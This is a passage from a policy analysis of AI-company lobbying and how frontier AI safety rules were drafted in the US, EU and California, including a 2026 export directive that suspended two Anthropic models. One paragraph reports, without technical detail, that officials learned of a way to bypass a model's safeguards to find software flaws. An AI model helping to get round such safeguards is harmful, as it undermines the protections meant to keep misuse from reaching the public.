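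The audit covers only people who filed. Congress did not ask GAO to look for lobbyists who should have registered and didn't, or to check whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place. Enforcement also starts from the register. Staff in Congress notify registered lobbyists who miss a report and refer those who don't respond to the US attorney's office in Washington, which can bring a civil or criminal case. An executive who never registered would not normally come to the office's attention this way. The office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 the missing reports had been filed in about 46% of these cases. It had one full-time compliance coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, although its officials told GAO that they had adequate resources.

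In 2013 the political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated that about one person lobbied without registering for every registered lobbyist. The estimate is rough, and many of these people may be acting legally, because advising a company on strategy without contacting officials does not make someone a lobbyist. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, found that close to half of the lobbyists who disappeared from the register between 2011 and 2012 still worked for the same employers. Some had probably changed duties, while others may have cut their lobbying to just under 20% of their time or stopped reporting it.

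Registration had also become more damaging to a person's career. In 2009 President Obama restricted the hiring of registered lobbyists into government, which gave anyone who hoped for such a job a reason to stay off the register. So disclosure does seem to change behaviour, though not always in the way its supporters want. The effect of the register is difficult to separate from that of the hiring restrictions, and there is much less evidence on whether registering changes what lobbyists ask officials for.

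A 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest gives another reason for caution. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Officials who deal with lobbyists every day may be more sceptical than the volunteers were, but the result suggests that telling officials who pays a lobbyist is a poor substitute for letting them hear from the other side.

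### What research on AI lobbying can show

Much of the influence that experts worry about never involves a lobbying contact. Agenda-setting came up most often in Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, followed by advocacy, which includes lobbying (13 interviews), influence over academic research (10), and information management (nine). The media and the prestige that makes officials inclined to trust a company each came up in seven. A company that pays for a university's research on AI risk could shape what officials later regard as the expert view. The company doesn't have to report that funding as lobbying unless it intends to use the research in lobbying contacts.

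The researchers chose interviewees for their relevant knowledge rather than at random, so the interviews are better for identifying these channels than for ranking them. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own safety techniques, including evaluations, can steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls. They don't measure how often officials have been swayed.

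The evidence that lobbying money changes AI policy is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI set spending records in the quarter when Trump signed the 2026 order, and both had reportedly supported voluntary vetting. They may have helped secure the order, or they may have spent more because Washington had started making decisions that affected them. Their reports would look the same either way. A quarterly total also can't show whether a company was asking for a stricter or weaker rule, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

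Research on other subjects also gives reason not to treat spending as a measure of success. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it got what it wanted. Wealthy organisations often lobbied against each other, and most attempts to change policy failed regardless of who paid for them. But the researchers studied only issues on which people were already lobbying, so they could not observe proposals that nobody made because they expected industry to defeat them. A lobbyist who makes a single call about one clause, such as the length of the review window, is also seeking much less than a change of policy.

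### The European Union publishes meetings

The European Union combines a register of lobbying organisations with lists of its officials' meetings. The register covers organisations that try to influence EU laws or policies, and has no equivalent of the 20% test. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, these organisations must register before they can do certain kinds of lobbying. They estimate their lobbying costs each year, usually as a range, and name the main laws and policies they are trying to influence.

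Since 2014, European commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of the Commission's departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, normally within two weeks. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to all its managers and started to publish minutes. These lists matter more than the register for a chief executive's visit, because the official must publish the meeting however little time the visitor spends lobbying.

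| | US register | EU register and meeting lists |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive's meeting | Not listed unless the executive is a lobbyist | The official lists the meeting |
| Date of the contact | Not reported | Published |
| What they discussed | Broad issues for the whole quarter | The subject and, since 2025, minutes |
| Spending | Quarterly, to the nearest $10,000 | Yearly, usually as a range |
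| Penalty for breaking the rules | A civil or criminal case | Removal from the register, and loss of access |

If the White House had followed the Commission's practice in May 2026, the public might have learned by early June which companies' representatives had met senior officials about the draft order, and some of what they discussed. Only 12 days passed between the postponement and the signing, so even with a two-week deadline, the last conversations could have been disclosed only after the order was signed. The Commission's rules also exclude spontaneous encounters, so an unplanned phone call might not have appeared. Minutes can give as little detail as the summaries that US agencies put in their dockets, and an official who writes them has little reason to record an awkward request in full.

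The EU system has a larger gap at the national level. Member state governments negotiate and vote on EU laws in the Council, but the register does not generally cover lobbying of ministers in their own capitals. An AI company that fails to persuade the Commission can lobby a national government instead, where disclosure rules may be much weaker. That government can then present the company's argument in Brussels as its national position.

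## How were other safety requirements for frontier AI drafted?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments worked on at least four other sets of safety requirements for frontier AI. In 2023 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and outsiders saw no drafts. In 2024 the Commerce Department published one draft of a proposed reporting rule. In 2025 the European Union finished a code of practice after releasing three drafts, and California passed a statute after making every amended version of the bill public. Public drafts made companies' influence easier to trace, but they didn't stop companies from winning changes.

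### The 2023 White House commitments

President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies on July 21, 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model.

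The White House disclosed some of the meetings it held before the announcement. In May, Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed the commitments in July. The White House then held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July to discuss the risks of AI, and the administration consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments. The White House published no draft, and its account doesn't show whether the civil rights leaders saw one.

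The July text's promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others that companies had already released. There is a good reason for this limit, since a model can't be tested before release once it is out. But the limit also meant the companies didn't have to do anything new about the products they were selling. Without public drafts, outsiders can't tell whether officials wrote the limit or a company asked for it.

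The commitments had no legal force. The White House called them a "bridge to government action", and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they had to lead to binding rules. Some of them soon did, in a limited way. On October 30, 2023, three months after the companies promised to protect their model weights and run safety tests, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It told the Commerce Department to make developers report how they protected their weights and how their models performed in safety tests, but it did not require them to protect the weights or run the tests.

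### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require these reports. The act lets a president demand information from companies to study whether US industry can support the national defence. Earlier presidential orders had passed this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment increasingly depend on AI, so the government needed to know which advanced models companies were building, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. Some Republicans and business groups had already objected that Congress did not write the act to oversee AI development.

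The proposal would have required a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to do the same. The bureau would then have sent each company questions about its models, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

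Anyone could comment on the proposal for 30 days. A company could keep business secrets out of the docket if it also filed a public version of its comment. The bureau had classified the proposal as significant, which brought it under OIRA's disclosure rules for meetings with outsiders.

The public could also compare the proposal with Biden's order. The order had counted a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The bureau proposed raising the threshold to 300 gigabits and dropping the single-site condition. The higher threshold would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the condition would have brought in clusters spread over several sites. A cloud company or researcher who thought either change was a mistake could have explained why before it took effect.

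Public comment came late, however. The bureau acknowledged that the order, which Biden had issued 11 months earlier without publishing a draft, dictated much of what companies would have to report. It asked the public mainly about how often companies should report, how to store the data and where to set the thresholds. The bureau had also sent companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. It could use their answers to write a better rule, but the act kept those answers confidential, so other commenters couldn't check them.

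President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further. If the rule had been final, the bureau would normally have needed another round of public comment to repeal it. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order a similar rule.

### Successive drafts of the EU code

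The EU's AI Act is a binding law that took effect in stages from August 2024. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and stricter duties on providers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. A company can decline to sign the code but must then show by other means that it complies with the act.

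The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It required them to have no financial interests in the outcome, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 people and organisations took part.

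| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closes | 427 submissions |
| November 14, 2024 | First draft | 354 submissions |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft | Written feedback until January 15 |
| March 2025 | Third draft | Written feedback until March 30 |
| July 10, 2025 | Final code | None before publication |

The chairs explained their changes in the second draft, somewhat as a US agency explains a final rule. The first draft, for example, would have required the safety report that a company sends to the AI Office to match the one it used internally to decide whether to release a model. The chairs removed this requirement after some respondents objected that it was onerous and might lead companies' lawyers to demand strict approval before staff could research risks. A reader who disagreed could answer that argument in the next round. But the chairs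 identified the objectors only as "some respondents", so the reader couldn't tell whether they were the companies that would have had to write the reports.

### Separate workshops for model providers

Providers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The Commission scheduled the first for October 23, 2024, before anyone outside had seen a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) explains that these companies had their own workshops because the code is mainly addressed to them. Participants could not attribute remarks to a speaker, but the AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process. Unlike OIRA's log, these minutes would have recorded arguments but not who made them.

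Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process in spring 2025. Their sources said the AI Office never gave the minutes to the other participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, 15 of the companies invited to the workshops, nearly half the total, were from the United States. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. During meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them there to expect only minor changes.

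Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for providers. A better defence is that drafters need companies to tell them whether a test is feasible, and that the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that, for this reason, the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Neither argument explains why the AI Office would withhold the minutes.

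Google complained of the opposite problem, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the full meetings, but the numbers mattered less because developers could also talk to the chairs directly.

The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about consultants hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that one of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The consultants reportedly reviewed or summarised written feedback for the drafters, so a biased consultant could have played down an objection without anyone noticing. The investigators did not identify any slanted summaries, and a professor of public management told them that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest.

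### What companies won and lost in the EU code

The second draft would have required every provider of the most capable models to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination", among other systemic risks. Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobbying papers to argue that assessing this risk should be optional. The third draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two rivals had coordinated, though they may both have copied a trade association's text.

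The chairs gave a different reason for the change, saying that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with such risks better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, disputes this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that most of those laws cover finished AI products or very large online platforms and could miss a discriminatory model that many smaller products use. Even if the Center is right, the chairs may have misjudged the law rather than given in to Google and Microsoft.

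Copyright provisions also became weaker. The second draft would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. Other changes between the two drafts went against companies' wishes, such as a stronger requirement for outside experts to assess the riskiest models, which CDT welcomed.

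Germany's lobbying register is a useful test because it publishes position papers as well as names and spending. One paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, lists a company's requests in detail. It does not name the company, but timestamps in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) suggest that it came from Microsoft's German subsidiary. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both describe the final code, so the requests can be compared with it.

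| Request in the position paper | Final code |
|---|---|
| Drop a report on a model's expected risks, due early in its development | Dropped |
| Make assessment by outside experts optional | Still required, except for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply |
| Stop requiring every provider to assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Still required |

The company therefore got one of these three requests in full. It had argued that the early report would be misleading because the company would have to write it before finishing and testing the model. The argument is reasonable, and the chairs might have accepted it from anyone. The paper apparently appeared on the register in April, three months before the final code. Written feedback on the third draft had closed by then, but an opponent who found the paper could still have written to the chairs.

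Discrimination did not return to the list of four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the drafts' division into more and less important risks, but according to CSET, some of that division remains because providers must always assess these four and decide for themselves which others apply. The chairs removed the separate "optional" category, and providers must now consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights.

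### The last months before the final code

After the March deadline, the chairs worked on the final text in private. Working group members told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent from about the third draft onward. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati wrote in a June 30 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest version. Five members of the European Parliament later complained that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Neither complaint includes documents showing who received what, so the evidence for early access is moderate.

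The final code dropped commitments to protect whistleblowers that had appeared in the second draft. It is unclear who wanted them removed. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had faced "challenging legal constraints", and they urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protections were limited. Outsiders who might have suggested a legally sound version learned of the removal only when the Commission published the code.

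Companies also had leverage because the code was voluntary. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the big companies stayed out, so the drafters had to offer enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its leverage, since it could make the code, perhaps in a stricter version, generally valid across the EU without anyone's signature. Industry groups did not see the result as a victory, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said the final code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act.

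The Commission and the member states approved the code in August 2025, and most of the large Western providers signed it. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code exempts companies from some of the energy reporting that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position.

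### A company letter and a California bill

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, followed a failed 2024 bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Before it was amended, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer for careless safety practices even if they had not yet harmed anyone. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators offering to support the bill if they amended it, and asked them to remove most enforcement before harm occurs. About three weeks later, an Assembly committee amended the bill so that the state could generally seek penalties only after serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said publicly that the amendments included several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

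Of these cases, this one has the best-documented link between a company's request and a changed clause. Anthropic's letter was public, anyone could compare the two versions of the bill, and the bill's author explained the change. People who preferred the stronger clause had about two weeks to object before the final votes.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but mainly against companies that break their own frameworks or fail to report incidents, not those whose frameworks are weak.

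In an open letter in August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law Newsom signed on September 29 contains a much narrower concession. It lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting standard that companies can follow instead of California's, but it does not accept signing the EU code as compliance. Others also wanted to avoid duplicate rules, so the clause might have appeared without OpenAI's letter.

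The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators deleted this requirement before the final votes in September. Technology companies had opposed audit requirements in other bills, but the published versions of SB 53 don't show who persuaded legislators to remove this one. Companies' public letters may not show it either, because a company can privately discuss clauses with legislators that its letter doesn't mention.

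### What can the comparison show about procedure?

| | White House commitments | Commerce proposal | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw drafts | The companies; no public draft | Everyone saw one | Everyone saw three; most providers reportedly saw the final text early | Everyone saw each amended version |
| Who could respond | People the White House consulted | Anyone, for 30 days | About 1,000 participants; providers also had workshops | Anyone, by letter or at hearings |
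| Contacts disclosed | Some meetings, but not what companies asked for | Public comments and OIRA meetings | The workshops, but reportedly not their minutes | Public letters, but not all private talks |
| Changes the public can trace | None | The definition of a large cluster | Discrimination, copyright, early risk reports, whistleblowers | Independent audits |
| Legal force | A promise | None, because it was never final | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | A binding statute |

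Researchers could find companies' changes to the EU code because the chairs published three drafts. Nobody can compare the 2023 White House commitments with an earlier version, so companies may have rewritten half of them or none. The row on traceable changes therefore doesn't show that companies influenced the EU code most or left the White House commitments untouched. Any ranking of procedures by the number of known concessions will make the more open ones look worse.

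The cases also differ in ways unrelated to procedure. Companies have more reason to fight over a text that regulators will use to judge compliance than over a promise they can break without penalty. The Commission was trying to cut regulation while the chairs were drafting the code, and the US government wrote to it in April 2025 to object to the code. The Commerce proposal ended because a different president took office. Four cases with this many differences are too few to isolate the effect of a public draft.

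Comparing two periods in the EU process avoids some of these problems, because the experts, the companies and the underlying law stayed the same. Companies won concessions both while drafts were public and after the process closed, but public drafts let other people respond. Within weeks of the third draft, CDT had published its objections to the treatment of fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission that the drafts were narrowing the law, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports. The final code gave those rights somewhat more weight, and Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on them. Outsiders could not defend the whistleblower commitments in the same way, because no later draft showed that they were at risk. This suggests that public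 drafts help, though US government pressure also grew in the later period.

Companies also had more bargaining power over voluntary requirements. They could threaten not to sign the White House commitments or the EU code, whereas the Commerce rule would have bound them without their agreement. But that rule depended on one president's instruction, which the next president withdrew on his first day in office without asking for public comment.

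## Which safeguards would apply to frontier model review?

The EU code and SB 53 were each a single text that outsiders could compare with earlier drafts. Frontier model review is harder to follow because officials conduct it through several instruments: an order, an unpublished framework, a classified benchmark, decisions about individual customers, testing agreements and, in June 2026, export controls. The accord adds standards that companies write for themselves. Each instrument has different safeguards. The main open legal question is whether agencies should have put the framework through notice and comment.

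### The instruments one by one

The table leaves out the lobbying register, which works the same way for every instrument.

| Instrument | What applies | What does not apply | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 order | Publication after signing; the Presidential Records Act | Notice and comment; OIRA's meeting log | Whether FOIA opens agencies' copies of drafts |
| The framework | FOIA | OIRA's log, unless agencies sent it for review | Notice and comment; whether officials may withhold the whole text |
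| The classified benchmark | FOIA, though the exemption for classified records will probably block release | Notice and comment, almost certainly | Whether a developer could contest its designation in court |
| The choice of trusted partners | FOIA | Notice and comment on each choice | Notice and comment on any general criteria; whether officials may withhold partners' names |
| Testing agreements | FOIA | Notice and comment | How much officials may withhold as business secrets |
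| Export-control directives | FOIA; constitutional claims | Notice and comment; court review under the APA | Whether export-control law covers access to an AI model |
| The accord's minimum standards | FOIA, for copies that agencies hold | Notice and comment; FACA, while only officials sit on the Super Intelligence Force | Whether the Force is itself an agency |

OIRA would log its contacts with outsiders about the framework only if agencies had submitted it as a significant rule. Submitting it that way would be odd, because the White House calls the framework voluntary.

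Even developers may learn little about the benchmark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that Trump told agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and set no deadline for a reply. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But if officials ask one company where to set the threshold, its competitors have almost no way of finding out, because the conversation may itself be classified.

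The APA does not require public comment on individual decisions about named organisations, such as trusted-partner decisions. It does require an agency that denies a written request to give the requester prompt notice and a brief explanation. A hospital or software firm may not benefit from this, because the developer usually nominates it and it may never have made a request itself. General criteria for choosing partners would look more like a rule, but officials have not published any.

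Testing agreements predate the order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer might negotiate over what CAISI tests, how long it has and whether it may publish the results. The APA exempts contracts from notice and comment, and an agreement with one company is not a general rule in any case. FOIA covers the agreements because CAISI is part of NIST, a federal agency.

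For the accord's minimum standards, FOIA covers only what the companies give officials. If one of the six companies shows officials its draft at a meeting but leaves no copy, there may be nothing to request.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The government's strongest intervention against an AI model in 2026 did not use the framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had just released. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Protect Democracy, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

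In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials did not publish the evidence that would settle the point. The company also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others.

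A private warning may have started the process. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials about the bypass. According to S&P Global (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, explaining that the department had evaluated the risk of letting the model spread. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handles such assessments.

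If Jassy did raise the matter privately, that was undisclosed influence whether or not it changed anything. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so it had more than one stake in the outcome. The warning may also have been entirely proper, since a company that finds a dangerous flaw should report it quickly and privately. But Anthropic could not answer the warning before the directive arrived, and no law required anyone to record it. Critics of the industry mostly worry about influence that weakens requirements, but in this case a company may have helped bring about a severe one.

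Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence it would not otherwise need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and that the government does not publish them. Kessler told the House committee that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Another department's objection can expose a weak argument that nobody outside government has heard, but the letter process did not guarantee other departments a chance to object.

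Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

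The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court decided whether the directive was lawful.

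### Why most of the APA did not apply

Congress exempted export controls from nearly all the procedures that might have exposed or slowed the directive. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts Commerce's functions under the 2018 act from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. Section 553 covers notice and comment. The sections after it include the rules for licences and for formal hearings, which ban private contacts. Sections 701 to 706 let people challenge an agency in court for breaking the APA or acting arbitrarily. The exemption does not cover section 552, which is FOIA, so Commerce must still answer requests for its letters.

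The exemption is sensible because foreign buyers could stock up before a control took effect if Commerce had to propose it and wait for comments. Alongside the exemption, Congress used to encourage agencies to consult. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* records that Congress, in an export law it mostly repealed in 2018, declared its intent that agencies propose new controls for public comment where practicable.

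The 2018 act does have its own comment requirement, in the section on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited. The process for identifying such technologies must include a notice-and-comment period. A challenger could have argued that Commerce may not put interim controls on a technology that has not been identified through that process. Legion did argue that the directive went beyond the act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

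Constitutional claims also survive the exemption. Anthropic won one in August 2026, in a separate dispute with the Department of War. In February the department had demanded that the company drop its limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered defence contractors to stop all business with the company and had it designated a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process by acting without notice when nothing was urgent. Commerce would have had a stronger case for urgency in June, because it was responding to a reported flaw in a model already on sale.

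### How voluntary is the review?

Formally, a developer can refuse frontier model review without penalty, because the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Wilson Sonsini notes that the disclaimer does not mention export controls, and that a model capable enough to be a covered frontier model is also a strong candidate for them. Officials can therefore honour the disclaimer and still take a model off the market under another law.

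At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models, and that companies now knew it could use them on anyone who bypassed the order's process, S&P Global reported. This is the best evidence that the review is not fully voluntary, because Kessler said it in public and his bureau issued the directive.

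Developers appear to have drawn the same conclusion before Kessler spoke. On June 26 another company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company was presumably OpenAI, which Protect Democracy alleges negotiated such an arrangement in late June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites two unnamed CNBC sources who said that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for the partners that would get their cyber models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

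Developers also face milder pressures to take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that Trump left open what happens to companies that stay out, so agencies have room to create incentives. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that such companies could be at a disadvantage for government contracts. A developer deciding whether to take part in the summer of 2026 had also seen officials act against Anthropic twice in four months, although the first dispute was unrelated to model review.

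The June directive is weaker evidence of compulsion than its timing suggests. Anthropic had not refused a review. It had worked with the government on testing before the launch, and the framework did not yet exist. Commerce also lifted the controls fairly quickly. The episode shows that the government can stop a model even if the developer has cooperated, but not that it punishes developers for declining review. Even so, a prudent developer would probably not treat the legally voluntary review as optional.

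### Is the framework really a legislative rule?

If the framework were a legislative rule, agencies would have broken the law by skipping notice and comment, and a court could set the framework aside. This argument assumes that agencies wrote the framework, that companies must follow it in practice, that it has legal effect, and that it is a final agency action.

Agency authorship is the easiest to establish. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to produce the framework, and the APA covers agencies even when they act on a president's instructions. The government could reply that the framework is the president's and that the APA does not cover presidents. That argument has worked where an agency only advised and the president decided, but here the director of the National Security Agency determines which models the framework covers.

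The points just described, especially Kessler's answer, support the argument of practical compulsion. The government would reply that feeling pressure is different from being under a legal duty. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar reply about EPA guidance on mining permits. Companies that wanted a permit had every reason to follow the guidance, but the court held that it was not a legislative rule because it imposed no legal requirements. Challengers would need to show more than that developers were nervous. Records of officials telling a developer that it could not release a model or add a partner without their approval would help a great deal.

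The argument is weakest on legal effect. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no known law, and the disclaimer confirms that the order creates no licensing power. Courts can still find a document binding, whatever the agency calls it. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit treated an EPA press release as a binding regulation because it announced that the agency would no longer consider a type of human study, which barred pesticide companies from relying on such studies. If the framework commits officials to rejecting any partner that fails certain criteria, a developer could argue that it is binding too. But unlike the pesticide companies, which needed EPA's approval by law, AI developers don't need anyone's approval under the order.

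The disclaimer may also help a challenger. If officials are in fact requiring developers to get approval, they cannot cite the order as their authority and would have to name another source of power. A court might then strike down the requirement for lack of authority without deciding whether it needed public comment. That ruling would help a developer that wanted to be left alone more than a group that wanted a say in the rules, because the agencies could not fix the problem by taking comments.

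A final agency action completes an agency's decision and has legal consequences. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in August applied this test pragmatically to an order that Hegseth had issued to contractors in an online post. The judge treated the order as final even though it was informal and Hegseth had no authority to issue it, partly because the department could enforce it by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts. A challenger could argue that Commerce's power over exports gives the government a similar way to enforce the framework. The government would answer that Hegseth had forbidden contractors to deal with Anthropic, whereas the framework invites developers to take part. It could add that nothing is final until officials decide about a particular model or partner.

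Even a challenger who proved all four premises would face the exception for military functions. The benchmark almost certainly falls within that exception, since an intelligence agency in the Department of War uses it to measure offensive cyber capabilities. The exception applies less clearly to rules about intellectual property or about which rural hospitals and community banks may use a model early, and a judge could require public comment on only those parts of the framework. The government could also claim good cause for skipping public comment, arguing that dangerous models were arriving too quickly to wait for a comment period. That argument would be more convincing for an interim rule with comments afterwards than for a rule the public may not read.

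The argument is respectable but, based on what is public, more likely to fail than succeed. It depends heavily on the wording of a seven-page document that officials are withholding, so the FOIA case may have to come first. If the argument succeeded, the agencies would have to publish a proposal and answer comments, but they would not have to reveal what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for when they edited the earlier draft.

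### Who could sue?

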